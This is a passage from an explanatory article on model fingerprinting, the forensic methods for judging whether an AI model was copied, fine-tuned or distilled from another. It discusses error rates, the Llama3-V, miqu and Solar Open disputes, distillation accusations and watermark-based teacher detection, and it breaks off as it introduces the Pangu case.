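# Open questions in model fingerprinting: what is still needed before stolen-model detection can be trusted

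## What a model fingerprint is and how a match is decided

Model fingerprinting is a set of techniques for testing whether one AI model was derived from another. The examiner compares a source model, owned by the party who fears theft, with a suspect model that someone else has published or offers as a service. A fingerprint is a measurable trait of the source model that should persist in any model derived from it and be absent from models trained independently. If the suspect model shows the trait, the examiner concludes that it probably came from the source.

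Training a large model is expensive, but copying its weights, the file of numbers that training produces, costs almost nothing. Anyone who has the file can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new data), quantize it (store the numbers at lower precision), prune it (delete weights that matter little) or merge it with another model. After any of these changes, the file no longer matches the original byte for byte, although it still contains most of what the owner paid for.

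### Two disputes from 2024

At the end of May 2024, a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. A user called pzc163 accused the team of theft on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The user pointed out that Llama3-V's structure and configuration file matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. Llama3-V's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units, also matched, including special symbols that the MiniCPM team had only just defined.

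OpenBMB, the group behind MiniCPM, posted its own investigation in the same thread. Llama3-V's weights ran correctly under MiniCPM's code once the parameters were renamed. OpenBMB also compared the models' behaviour on a task it had trained MiniCPM to do, reading characters on bamboo slips from China's Warring States period. It had labelled the training scans itself and never published them. On 1,000 such images, Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer 87% of the time, while the other pairs of models in the test had no answers in common. Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM misread 194, including 182 that both misread. If their errors had been independent, both would have misread only about 46 of the same images. That baseline is too low because some characters are harder for any model, but the gap is large. It also follows from these figures that the two models gave the same wrong reading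 on roughly 118 of the 182 images.

The zeros for the other pairs are weaker evidence than they look, because those models had never seen the characters and would have failed the test whether or not anyone had stolen anything. The test is persuasive because the training data was private, so Llama3-V had no obvious honest way to learn the skill. The South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* reported that the two students conceded that their architecture was "very similar" and apologised, and that the team withdrew the model.

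The second case involved much less testing. Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a strong language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* lists the clues that pointed to the French company Mistral: the model expected prompts in Mistral's format, and people guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Mensch did not ask for the model's removal and only joked that the uploader "might consider attribution".

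In both cases somebody who knew the truth eventually told it. Fingerprinting has to work when nobody does.

### Intrinsic and embedded fingerprints

The MiniCPM team used as evidence a trait its model already had, not one added in case of theft, which makes the trait an intrinsic fingerprint. The idea is older than today's language models. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) fingerprints classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The fingerprint consists of inputs near the classification boundary, where a small change flips the label, and the labels the classifier gives them. Two classifiers from different laboratories are less likely to agree on these inputs than on a clear photograph of a cat, because their boundaries may not be in exactly the same place.

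An embedded fingerprint is a signal that the owner adds to a model before release, by extra training or by editing the weights. Typically, the owner trains the model to give an odd answer to a secret question and later asks the suspect model that question.

Researchers disagree about whether an embedded signal counts as a fingerprint. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark for language models, class every embedded signal as a watermark and keep "fingerprint" for intrinsic traits. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) does the same and calls the looser usage misleading. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) gives a practical reason for the distinction, which is that an owner cannot embed a mark in a model that has already leaked. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language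 Models*, use "fingerprinting" for both, because much recent work on secret questions already goes by that name. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the word for an identifier that differs in each customer's copy, so that the owner can tell which customer leaked the model. The broad usage in Xu and colleagues is more convenient for judging verdicts, since intrinsic and embedded signals both lead to a claimed match and either can mislead.

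The examiner's access matters as much as the type of signal. With white-box access, the examiner can read the suspect's weights, as anyone could with Llama3-V and miqu. With black-box access, the examiner can only send queries and read the answers. This is usually the case when the host, the party running the suspect model, keeps it on its own servers. Some black-box services return the probability of each possible answer, while others return only the answer.

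### From probe to verdict

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) split the procedure into the three steps named in their title, *Queries, Representation & Detection*. They wrote about image classifiers. In a hypothetical example, a company owns a model that names birds in photographs, and a competitor launches an app that does the same job suspiciously well. The company can query the app but cannot see inside it.

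In the query step, the company chooses probes, the inputs it will send. It picks 20 photographs that its own model gets wrong. Clear photographs of robins would be useless because every decent bird model labels them correctly. A photograph of a bird usually has one right label and many wrong ones, so shared mistakes are more informative than shared correct answers.

The representation then turns the answers into something the company can compare. Here it is just the list of 20 labels from each model.

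In detection, the company compares the app's labels with its own model's and decides whether the app's model is derived from the company's. The two give the same wrong label on 17 of the 20 photographs, a score of 0.85. To interpret that score, the company needs to know how often unrelated models agree with its own. It runs the same photographs through ten bird models it knows are independent, and they agree with its model on between 2 and 7 of the 20. The company sets the threshold at 10, and the app is well above it, so the verdict is "derived".

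Each step can be done in other ways. Godinot and colleagues describe probes drawn at random, probes that an algorithm moves towards the classification boundary, and clusters of variants around a single image. The representation can be a table of similarities between a model's answers instead of the answers themselves. For detection, some methods measure the distance between the two representations, and others train a separate classifier to output a probability of theft. Either way, the owner needs a pool of unrelated models to set the threshold. A simple baseline by Godinot and colleagues did about as well as the published methods on the image benchmarks they tried, so more elaborate choices are not always better.

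The same procedure works for language models, but with different probes. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a minimal version for customers who want to check whether they are being served the advertised model. Each probe asks for a single token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at one step. Repeating a probe gives a distribution of answers, and the distributions from all the probes form the model's representation. Detection uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. Across 165 commercially served models, two halves of one model's answers were about ten times closer together than answers from different models. With all 40 probe cells, the equal error rate was 7.3%. This is the error rate at the threshold where the test is as likely to accept two different models as a match as it is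 to reject a true match. If that rate were the same for every model, comparing one model with the other 164 would produce about twelve false matches.

With white-box access the examiner can often skip the probes and compute the representation from the weights. Xu and colleagues give the usual comparison, the cosine similarity between the source's fingerprint $f$ and the suspect's fingerprint $f^{(s)}$, each written as a list of numbers:

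$$\frac{\langle f, f^{(s)} \rangle}{\|f\| \, \|f^{(s)}\|}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. If the fingerprint is a set of secret questions, the score is the share of questions for which the suspect model gives the expected answer.

### What a fingerprint has to do well

Godinot and colleagues ask for four qualities in a test. It should be effective, meaning it flags an exact copy; robust, meaning it still flags the copy after alterations such as fine-tuning or pruning; unique, meaning it does not flag independent models; and efficient, meaning it needs few queries. Xu and colleagues add stealth: the host should not be able to recognise a probe, because it could then block the probe or answer it differently. Stealth is a serious worry because *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues,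 2025) describes attacks that defeated most of the black-box methods it examined. Embedded fingerprints should also be harmless, meaning that adding the signal does not make the model worse.

Fingerprinting papers use the word "reliability" in different ways. Xu and colleagues use it for what Godinot and colleagues call uniqueness, while Nasery and colleagues note that other work uses it to mean effectiveness.

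These qualities can conflict. Loosening a test so that it tolerates more changes to a model tends to make it match more unrelated models too. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) argues for a new method because fingerprints taken from weights can fail when someone transforms the model, while fingerprints taken from internal representations, the numbers a model computes while processing an input, can look alike in unrelated models.

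### Counting the errors

Researchers test a fingerprinting method on pairs of models whose history they know. A positive pair is a source model and a model derived from it, while a negative pair is a source model and an independent one. The method scores each pair, and the researchers count how often it is wrong. The ten pairs below are invented.

| Pair | Truth | Score | Flagged at 0.55 | Flagged at 0.75 |
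|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | derived | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| B | derived | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| C | derived | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| D | independent | 0.70 | yes | no |
| E | derived | 0.60 | yes | no |
| F | independent | 0.50 | no | no |
| G | derived | 0.40 | no | no |
| H | independent | 0.30 | no | no |
| I | independent | 0.20 | no | no |
| J | independent | 0.10 | no | no |

The true positive rate is the share of positive pairs that the test flags. At a threshold of 0.55, the test flags A, B, C and E but misses G, so the rate is 4 out of 5, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of negative pairs that the test flags. D is the only negative pair flagged at this threshold, so the rate is 1 out of 5, or 20%. If the threshold is raised to 0.75, the test no longer flags D or E, so the true positive rate falls to 60% and the false positive rate falls to 0%.

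AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive pair scores above a randomly chosen negative pair. With five of each, there are 25 comparisons. A, B and C score above all five negatives, E above four and G above three, so the positive pair scores higher in 22 of the 25 comparisons and the AUC is 0.88. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect method would get 1.

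Before making a public accusation, an owner needs to know how many thefts the method catches when false accusations are very rare, which an AUC of 0.88 does not show. The "true positive rate at 1% false positives" measures this. To compute it, the researcher picks the lowest threshold that flags at most 1% of negative pairs and reports the share of positive pairs above it. In the table, that threshold is just above 0.70, and the true positive rate is 60%. Godinot and colleagues report the same measure at 5% false positives.

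The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two fingerprinting methods. Shao and colleagues compared TRAP, which searches for a string of characters that makes the source model produce a chosen answer, with Model Equality Testing, a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. TRAP had the better AUC, 0.712 against 0.654, but at a 1% false positive rate it detected only 23% of the derived models, while Model Equality Testing detected 36%.

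The five negative pairs in the invented table are too few to show a false positive rate of 1%, a problem that also affects real evaluations. With five pairs, the measured rate can only move in steps of 20 percentage points. Even if a threshold fixed in advance flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 independent negative pairs with no false alarms. False positive rates for intrinsic fingerprints are generally estimated from counts like these, and Godinot and colleagues warn that fingerprinting, unlike watermarking, has no theoretical guarantee on false alarms.

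How much to trust a match depends partly on how likely it was, before the test, that the model was derived from the source. Suppose careful measurement shows that a test catches 90% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of independent ones. If an owner runs it on 1,000 models from a public repository, ten of which are derived from the source, they should expect nine correct matches and about ten false ones, so any given match is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If the owner instead tests a single suspect because other evidence already made theft as likely as not, a match is right about 99 times in 100. Both calculations assume that the 1% rate applies to the models being tested, but researchers measured it on whatever models they happened to collect, not on the suspect and the independent models most similar to it.

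## What counts as a stolen model: copies, derivatives and distilled models

An error rate means little until the tester has decided which pairs of models count as derived. People use the word "stolen" for very different situations. Someone may copy a weights file and run it unchanged, or alter the weights after copying them. Someone who never sees the weights may train a new model on the source model's answers, which is called distillation. Sometimes two models look alike although neither was derived from the other, because their developers trained them on overlapping data or used the same architecture (the arrangement of a model's layers).

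| Relation | Trace that should remain | Access that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Identical weights and identical answer probabilities | White-box, at once; black-box, by comparing many answers |
| Copied and altered weights | Weights that still correlate with the source's; many of the same habits and mistakes | White-box; black-box less reliably as the alterations grow |
| Distillation | Nothing in the weights that matches the source's; some of its wording, habits and mistakes | The suspect's answers, preferably with the probability of each token |
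| Independent training | Nothing that depends on the source, though common data can produce common answers | None directly; training records and earlier versions of the model help |

White-box access is normally stronger than black-box access, but comparing a distilled student's weights with its teacher's is pointless, because the two models may not even have the same number of layers. The examiner can instead use the student's weights to calculate the exact probability the student assigns to any text, including text generated by the suspected teacher.

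A shared architecture proves little by itself, since developers reuse each other's published architectures. In the Llama3-V dispute, the matching configuration file was a reason to look further, but the bamboo slips were much stronger evidence.

### A definition and some hard cases

Shao and colleagues call a model derived from another if it "inherits a substantial portion of its learned parameters" and, as a result, its behaviour. It doesn't matter how the second developer got the weights, or whether the model was later fine-tuned or quantized. Copied models therefore count as derived, while distilled models and accidental look-alikes do not. This definition can miss one of the threats that motivate their work, thieves who replicate what a closed model can do, because such thieves need not inherit any of its parameters.

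They also give no figure for "substantial". A fine-tuned copy can be classified without one, because fine-tuning usually shifts the weights only slightly, but a merged model can't. Suppose a developer averages two models, A and B, and gives A's weights nine times the influence of B's. The result surely derives from A, but nobody has set the cut-off that would decide whether it also derives from B.

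Developers mostly merge models that share a base, which makes copying even harder to prove. If A and B are both fine-tuned from the same public model, a merged model built on that base will resemble A whether or not it contains any of A's fine-tuning. A's owner contributed only the small difference between A and the base, and a test that compares whole sets of weights hardly measures that difference.

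Some models get their weights from one company and their skills from another. To make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, DeepSeek took the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and fine-tuned them on reasoning text generated by its larger model, DeepSeek-R1. *AttnDiff* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier words when it produces the next one. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and three other distilled models scored at least 0.987 in similarity to the base models whose weights they had inherited. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the teacher instead, and correctly picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all six models in DeepSeek's distilled series.

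Both results are right. Under the definition by Shao and colleagues, the model derives from Qwen2.5, not from DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs it was trained on to reason. If an outsider had trained it without permission, DeepSeek could run a weight fingerprint, get a correct negative result and still have a reasonable grievance.

Two models can also resemble each other because both learned from a third. They count as independent under the definition, but a test that only compares answers may well match them. Rawat and colleagues found a possible case in GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published. Of the candidates they tried, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview seemed most likely to be its teachers. OpenAI might have trained GPT-OSS on its rivals' text, but DeepSeek-R1 showed signs of training on the output of o1, an earlier OpenAI model, so the resemblance may come from a common ancestor.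 Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, call their conclusion about GPT-OSS highly uncertain.

An examiner can't tell from a similarity score which model was derived from the other, so other evidence is needed. Release dates sometimes help. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, was much more similar to DeepSeek-R1 than its November 2024 preview version was, and DeepSeek-R1 came out between the two.

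### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory on the distillation of American models. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. DeepSeek allegedly used the text to train its V3 and R1 models, and Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi-K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique, but object to the scale of the extraction and to the use of proxy resellers to get around regional restrictions and terms of use.

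The published evidence of distillation comes from what providers observed of accounts and queries on their own services. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists accounts with similar registration and payment details, thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, and MiniMax redirecting its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. Earlier accusations relied on the same kind of evidence. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google cited an attack with 100,000 queries. In accusing DeepSeek and Moonshot, the NSA, CISA and FBI name the teacher models and the skills taken, but they don't describe any test that found traces of those teachers in R1 or Kimi-K3.

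Traffic is good evidence that somebody collected text, but weaker evidence of what they did with it. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary internal software work, so some of its traffic probably never became training data.

The dates are also a problem. The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The twelve include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after the original R1. DeepSeek later released updated versions of both models, so the allegation may be true of those. The agencies may also have unpublished evidence. Readers can't tell from the published allegation which version was supposedly distilled from which model.

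Neither SecureWorld nor CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* includes a reply from any of the six companies. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese government had responded through its embassy to a similar but more general White House accusation in April 2026, calling it "pure slander".

### Finding a teacher from its student

A test of the finished models could supply what the traffic logs lack. The obvious approach is to ask how well the student predicts text by each suspected teacher, but this tends to pick the teacher whose text is easiest for any model to predict. Rawat and colleagues therefore compare the student with a reference model, ideally the one from which its training started. If $\ell_S$ is the student's average prediction error per token and $\ell_R$ the reference model's, the score for a text $y$ by a candidate teacher is

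$$\ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y)$$

Suppose the student's error falls from 1.1 to 0.8 on teacher A's text and from 0.7 to 0.6 on teacher B's. The student still predicts B's text better, but it has improved more on A's, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students and kept the 19 whose performance had improved. Their method, which uses a reference model, picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Without the reference model, the same measure got none right when the teacher was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. The choice of reference can also greatly affect accuracy. For Llama students of GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy fell from 100% to zero when a plain base model replaced an instruction-tuned reference (one already trained to follow instructions).

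Picking the best of several candidates always names one as the teacher, even when the real teacher isn't among them. Rawat and colleagues allow the answer "none of these" by requiring the leading candidate to beat the runner-up by a margin, which they set using other models. With this requirement, the test detected 13 of the 19 students, including all 12 students of the two teachers that write out their reasoning but only one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't. When they set the margin without any students of the teacher in question and then removed that teacher from the list, the test named a wrong model in 5 of 19 cases. An owner could reduce this risk by distilling a few students from its own model and using them to set the margin.

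Hidden reasoning is an obstacle mainly for outsiders, because a model's owner can generate the full reasoning text. When Rawat and colleagues scored DeepSeek-R1 on its final answers alone, accuracy on the real-world students fell from 100% to zero. Many commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so an independent examiner would often face the same problem.

Other work examines the student model's internals. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a method that needs the student's weights but neither the teacher's weights nor the training data. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, and *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) looks for a teacher's influence in which sub-networks the student uses. It leaves to future work students that learn from a teacher's ratings of their answers without training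 on its text.

### Marking the answers in advance

An owner who expects distillation can put a fingerprint in the teacher's text, since that is all the student receives. In the usual scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which part of the vocabulary counts as "green" at each step, and the teacher chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student that trains on enough of this text learns some of the same bias.

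Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, try to get more of the lean into the student for the same loss of quality. They use a second model, the proxy, as a stand-in for the unknown student. At each step they adjust the teacher's preference for token $t$ in proportion to

$$q_t\,(\mathbb{I}[t \in S] - L)$$

where $q_t$ is the proxy's probability for the token, $S$ is the green list, the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for green tokens and 0 for others, and $L$ is the total probability that the proxy gives to green tokens. Green tokens get a push up and the rest a push down. The push is larger for tokens the proxy already finds likely, which a student should absorb more easily.

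To test a suspect, the owner measures how often it prefers green tokens. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's output has nothing to do with the key. If green tokens make up a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary and the suspect's average over $n$ different contexts is $g > \gamma$, an upper bound on the probability of such a result by chance is

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

With half the vocabulary green, an average of 55% over 1,000 contexts gives a $p$ of about 0.007. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the method reached a $p$ of 0.01, against 0.09 for the ordinary green-list scheme at the same teacher accuracy. A $p$ of 0.01 would usefully support an existing suspicion, but it would not be enough for an owner who screens hundreds of models.

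Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, keep ordinary watermarks and improve the detection. Their method needs only the suspect's text:

1. The owner collects the suspect's answers, and also has the teacher answer similar questions under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that it never used in service.
2. The owner feeds each collection to a small, clean model and computes the gradient, the direction in which that model's weights would have to move to make the text more likely.
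3. The owner removes the directions common to the output of unmarked models and checks which key's gradient lies closest to the suspect's. If the suspect never learned from text marked with the real key, that key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first.

Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 student models with 24 architectures. At a 0.1% false positive rate, they detected 79% when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. Their baseline, an earlier method, detected 29% and 1.3% respectively.

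These students were trained only on marked text, which makes detection easier. In the three-token setting, detection was no better than chance when 10% or less of the training examples carried the mark, and exceeded 90% (at a looser 1% false positive rate) once 75% did. If a company draws on a dozen teachers from four providers, as the agencies allege DeepSeek did, each provider's key could mark only a small share of the training examples. The examiner also has to guess what subject the student was trained on. Students of mathematical reasoning text were easy to detect with similar questions, but the rate fell to 14% with school mathematics problems, even in the easiest setting, and to 5% with programming questions.

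Ordinary further training weakened detection the most. After the students had trained on clean reasoning text from other subjects, Chang and colleagues could detect only 1% of them at a 1% false positive rate, and the students had become better at mathematics. An older detector still identified 82%, using the students' weights and the exact text they had learned from. Chang and colleagues treat this as an idealized case, because an examiner normally lacks that text. But a provider that logged suspicious accounts' exchanges may have much of it, and DeepSeek publishes R1's weights. Combining logged text with published weights looks like the most promising way to check accusations like those in the advisory.

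Some fingerprints may need less exposure to carry over into a distilled model. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes PROSE, a fingerprint that appears in answers to one chosen kind of question. When 5% of a student's 1,000 training examples were of that kind, 57 of 100 test answers carried the fingerprint, well above the threshold of 22. With no such examples, none of the answers did. All the training examples came from the teacher, so the result does not show that PROSE would survive if they were mixed with other models' text.

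Commercial watermarks are arriving too late for the campaigns in the advisory. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026), Anthropic announced a watermark for future Claude models and promised to extend it to older ones over the following months. Text collected before then carries no such mark. Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with EU rules on labelling AI-generated text and doesn't mention distillation. However, the watermark is a version of SynthID, and Chang and colleagues detected 96% of 50 student models using SynthID in the three-token setting, at a 1% false positive rate. Code carries less of the mark because a program leaves few choices of wording, and programming is among the skills the six companies allegedly took.

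### Derivation and legal wrong

Even a correct finding that one model derives from another does not establish wrongdoing. Alibaba releases Qwen weights for others to build on, and DeepSeek includes "Qwen" in the names of the student models it made from them. A match can also point to the wrong party. Mistral had retrained the leaked miqu model from Llama 2, so a perfect weight test would have linked the file to Meta, which had offered Llama 2 for reuse, as well as to Mistral.

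The clearest legal claim over distillation is usually breach of contract, because providers' terms of use often forbid training competing models on their models' answers. These terms generally bind only those who accept them. The developers of s1.1-32B, another student that Rawat and colleagues traced to DeepSeek-R1, trained it on datasets of R1's answers. A developer who downloads such a dataset may never have had an account with the teacher's owner, and testing the student cannot show how its developer obtained the answers.

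Copyright may not protect a model against distillation. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, argues that AI outputs lack the human author that copyright requires, so training on them does not infringe copyright under traditional doctrine. Karim cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a US court refused copyright to a work whose applicant had named a machine as the sole author. That ruling doesn't settle whether copyright protects an output that a person has shaped through detailed instructions. Karim also argues that distillation copies how a model behaves, and that copyright does not protect systems or methods of operation, whoever the author is.

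Copying weights looks more like ordinary theft, but the authorship objection may apply there too, since a training algorithm produces the numbers. Trade-secret law doesn't require an author and could protect weights that a company keeps to itself. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets, though that case concerned the chips and software in Google's data centres. Once an owner publishes the weights, they are no longer secret, and the owner has to rely on the licence. The Llama3-V dispute ended in an apology and the miqu dispute in a joke about attribution, so neither produced a ruling on copied weights.

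## False matches between independently trained models

Uniqueness, the requirement that a test not flag independent models, is hard to establish because it covers models the designers have never seen. Designers can check effectiveness by copying the source model and testing the copy, but they can't test every model that others have trained or will train. Instead, they test a sample of independent models and assume that others will score similarly.

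An examiner has to compare a suspect model's similarity score with the scores of independently trained models that are comparable to the suspect. Two developers who choose the same architecture, size and training recipe may end up with models that resemble each other far more than two models picked at random. An examiner who has only seen random pairs could mistake that resemblance for theft.

### The accusation against Solar Open

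On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI, publicly claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from another Korean start-up, Upstage, was a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air. GLM-4.5-Air was made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI, one of the six companies in the September 2026 advisory). Upstage had just unveiled Solar Open 100B as one of five teams in a government project to build national models from scratch. KoreaTechDesk reported that the science ministry judges originality by evidence such as random initial weights and a fully traceable training history. It also reported that reusing trained weights disqualifies a model, so the accusation put Upstage's place in the project at risk.

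Ko had compared the models' LayerNorm weights. At each LayerNorm step, a language model rescales the numbers passing through it to keep them in a manageable range, then multiplies each one by a learned weight. Solar and GLM both have 4,096 of these weights per step, and Ko computed the cosine similarity between the two models' lists.

Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* gives the result as 96.8%, while Sionic AI's later correction, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, gives 0.99. Both figures probably summarize the same data. In the correction, the cosine similarity ranges from 0.94 to 0.99 over 47 layers and averages 0.95. The 0.99 comes from the best-matching layer, and 96.8% could be an average over a few selected layers. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* describes it as the similarity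 "in certain sections", which would fit, but Ko deleted the original report and the news coverage doesn't explain the calculation.

Upstage responded on 2 January with a briefing for about 70 people from industry and government, also streamed on YouTube. Digital Today reported that Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, disclosed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The logs included loss curves, which track the model's prediction error. KoreaTechDesk reported that the error started high and fell gradually, as it should when training begins from random weights. A copy of GLM would normally have started with a low error.

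Kim also argued that LayerNorm weights look alike in all large language models. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reported that Upstage had repeated the comparison using Pearson correlation instead and found no match. Ko apologised within two days of the accusation. In the statement quoted by Venture Square, Ko accepted that similar layer values were not enough to conclude that the models shared weights.

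Upstage's logs were better evidence than some of its arguments. Kim pointed out that LayerNorm weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model, and concluded that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. That doesn't follow, because comparing LayerNorm weights gives no information about the rest. KoreaTechDesk misreported the figure as the share of Solar's parameters that matched GLM's. Kim's tokenizer figures were more relevant. The two tokenizers share about 80,000 entries, which is 41% of Solar's 196,000, and Kim put the usual overlap within a family at more than 70%. But a thief can replace a copied model's tokenizer, so even a small overlap is only weak evidence that the weights are original.

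### Why unrelated models scored 0.99

Developers usually set every LayerNorm weight to 1 before training, and most of the weights are still positive afterwards. Any two lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction, and this alone produces a high cosine. Take two imaginary models with four weights each:

$$a = (0.9,\ 1.1,\ 1,\ 1) \qquad b = (1.1,\ 0.9,\ 1,\ 1)$$

Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up gives 3.98. Each list has a squared length of 4.02, so the cosine is 3.98/4.02, or 0.99. Yet training moved the first two weights in opposite directions in the two models. To see this, subtract each list's mean, which is 1:

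$$a' = (-0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0,\ 0) \qquad b' = (0.1,\ -0.1,\ 0,\ 0)$$

The cosine of these centered lists is their Pearson correlation, which here is −1. The original cosine is still 0.99, even though the models are as different as they could be in everything training changed.

A general formula shows how much of a cosine comes from the means. If the lists have means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$, and correlation $r$, then

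$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\mu_a\mu_b + r\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}{\sqrt{\mu_a^2+\sigma_a^2}\,\sqrt{\mu_b^2+\sigma_b^2}}$$

If the lists are unrelated, $r$ is 0, and a standard deviation of 10% of the mean in each list gives a cosine of 0.99. A standard deviation of 23% gives 0.95, the average that Sionic AI found for Solar and GLM. A high cosine between LayerNorm weights therefore mostly means that the weights vary little relative to their mean.

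For its correction, Sionic AI computed both measures for Solar and GLM, and for two models whose history it knew. One was INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and the other was Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently.

| Pair | Relation | Cosine at the best-matching layer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | disputed | 0.99 | about 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | derived | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |
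| Solar and Phi | independent | 0.99 | about 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | independent | 0.99 | about 0.02 |

By the measure used in the original accusation, Phi matched Solar as closely as GLM did. One comparison with an unrelated model would have been enough to stop the accusation. After centering, only the true derivative stands out. Two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.016, positive or negative, so values of 0.01 and 0.02 look like chance.

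Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. In a fine-tuned copy, layer 10 should resemble the original's layer 10 more than its layer 30. The correlation averaged 0.013 for layers in the same position and 0.011 for the others, so there was no sign of layer-by-layer copying. The exact decimals are less reliable than they look. The correction lists a standard deviation of 0.0012 for the cosines of matching layers, but with an average of 0.95, a single layer at 0.99 would raise the standard deviation to about 0.006. An error of that size could not make a correlation of 1.0 look like 0.01.

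### What the correction left open

A correlation near zero is good evidence that Solar is not an ordinary fine-tuned copy that keeps GLM's LayerNorm weights, but it does not prove that Upstage trained Solar from scratch. Sionic AI itself concludes that LayerNorm weights alone are not enough to determine this, and the ones it examined make up less than 0.0002% of the model.

A copier could also have destroyed the correlation by shuffling the model's 4,096 channels. The channels have no natural order, so shuffling them the same way throughout the model changes the file but not the answers it produces. The copy's LayerNorm weights would then be in a different order from the original's, and the correlation would fall to about zero. *FNF* (2026), which proposes a fingerprint based on networks of neurons that work together, notes that such shuffling defeats simple fingerprints that compare weights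 directly.

INTELLECT-3 is an easy positive example, too. Its developers changed more than 90% of the LayerNorm weights in the first three layers but fewer than 10% from the fourteenth layer on. A copier who trained GLM on trillions more tokens would presumably change many more, and nobody in this dispute measured how fast the correlation falls with further training. The training record is therefore better evidence for Upstage than the correlation is. Forging a consistent series of checkpoints, from random weights to the finished model, would be far more work than shuffling channels.

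Sionic AI recommends that future investigations use more robust fingerprints, including REEF, which is based on centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares how two models arrange the same set of inputs internally. However, *FNF* reports consistently high CKA scores even between clearly unrelated language models. *FNF* promotes a competing method, so its criticism is not impartial. Still, an accuser who switched from cosines to CKA without testing unrelated models could easily repeat Ko's mistake.

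### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

A similar accusation from 2025 remains unresolved. On 30 June that year, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made it by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, typically by copying some of its layers several times, and then training the result further.

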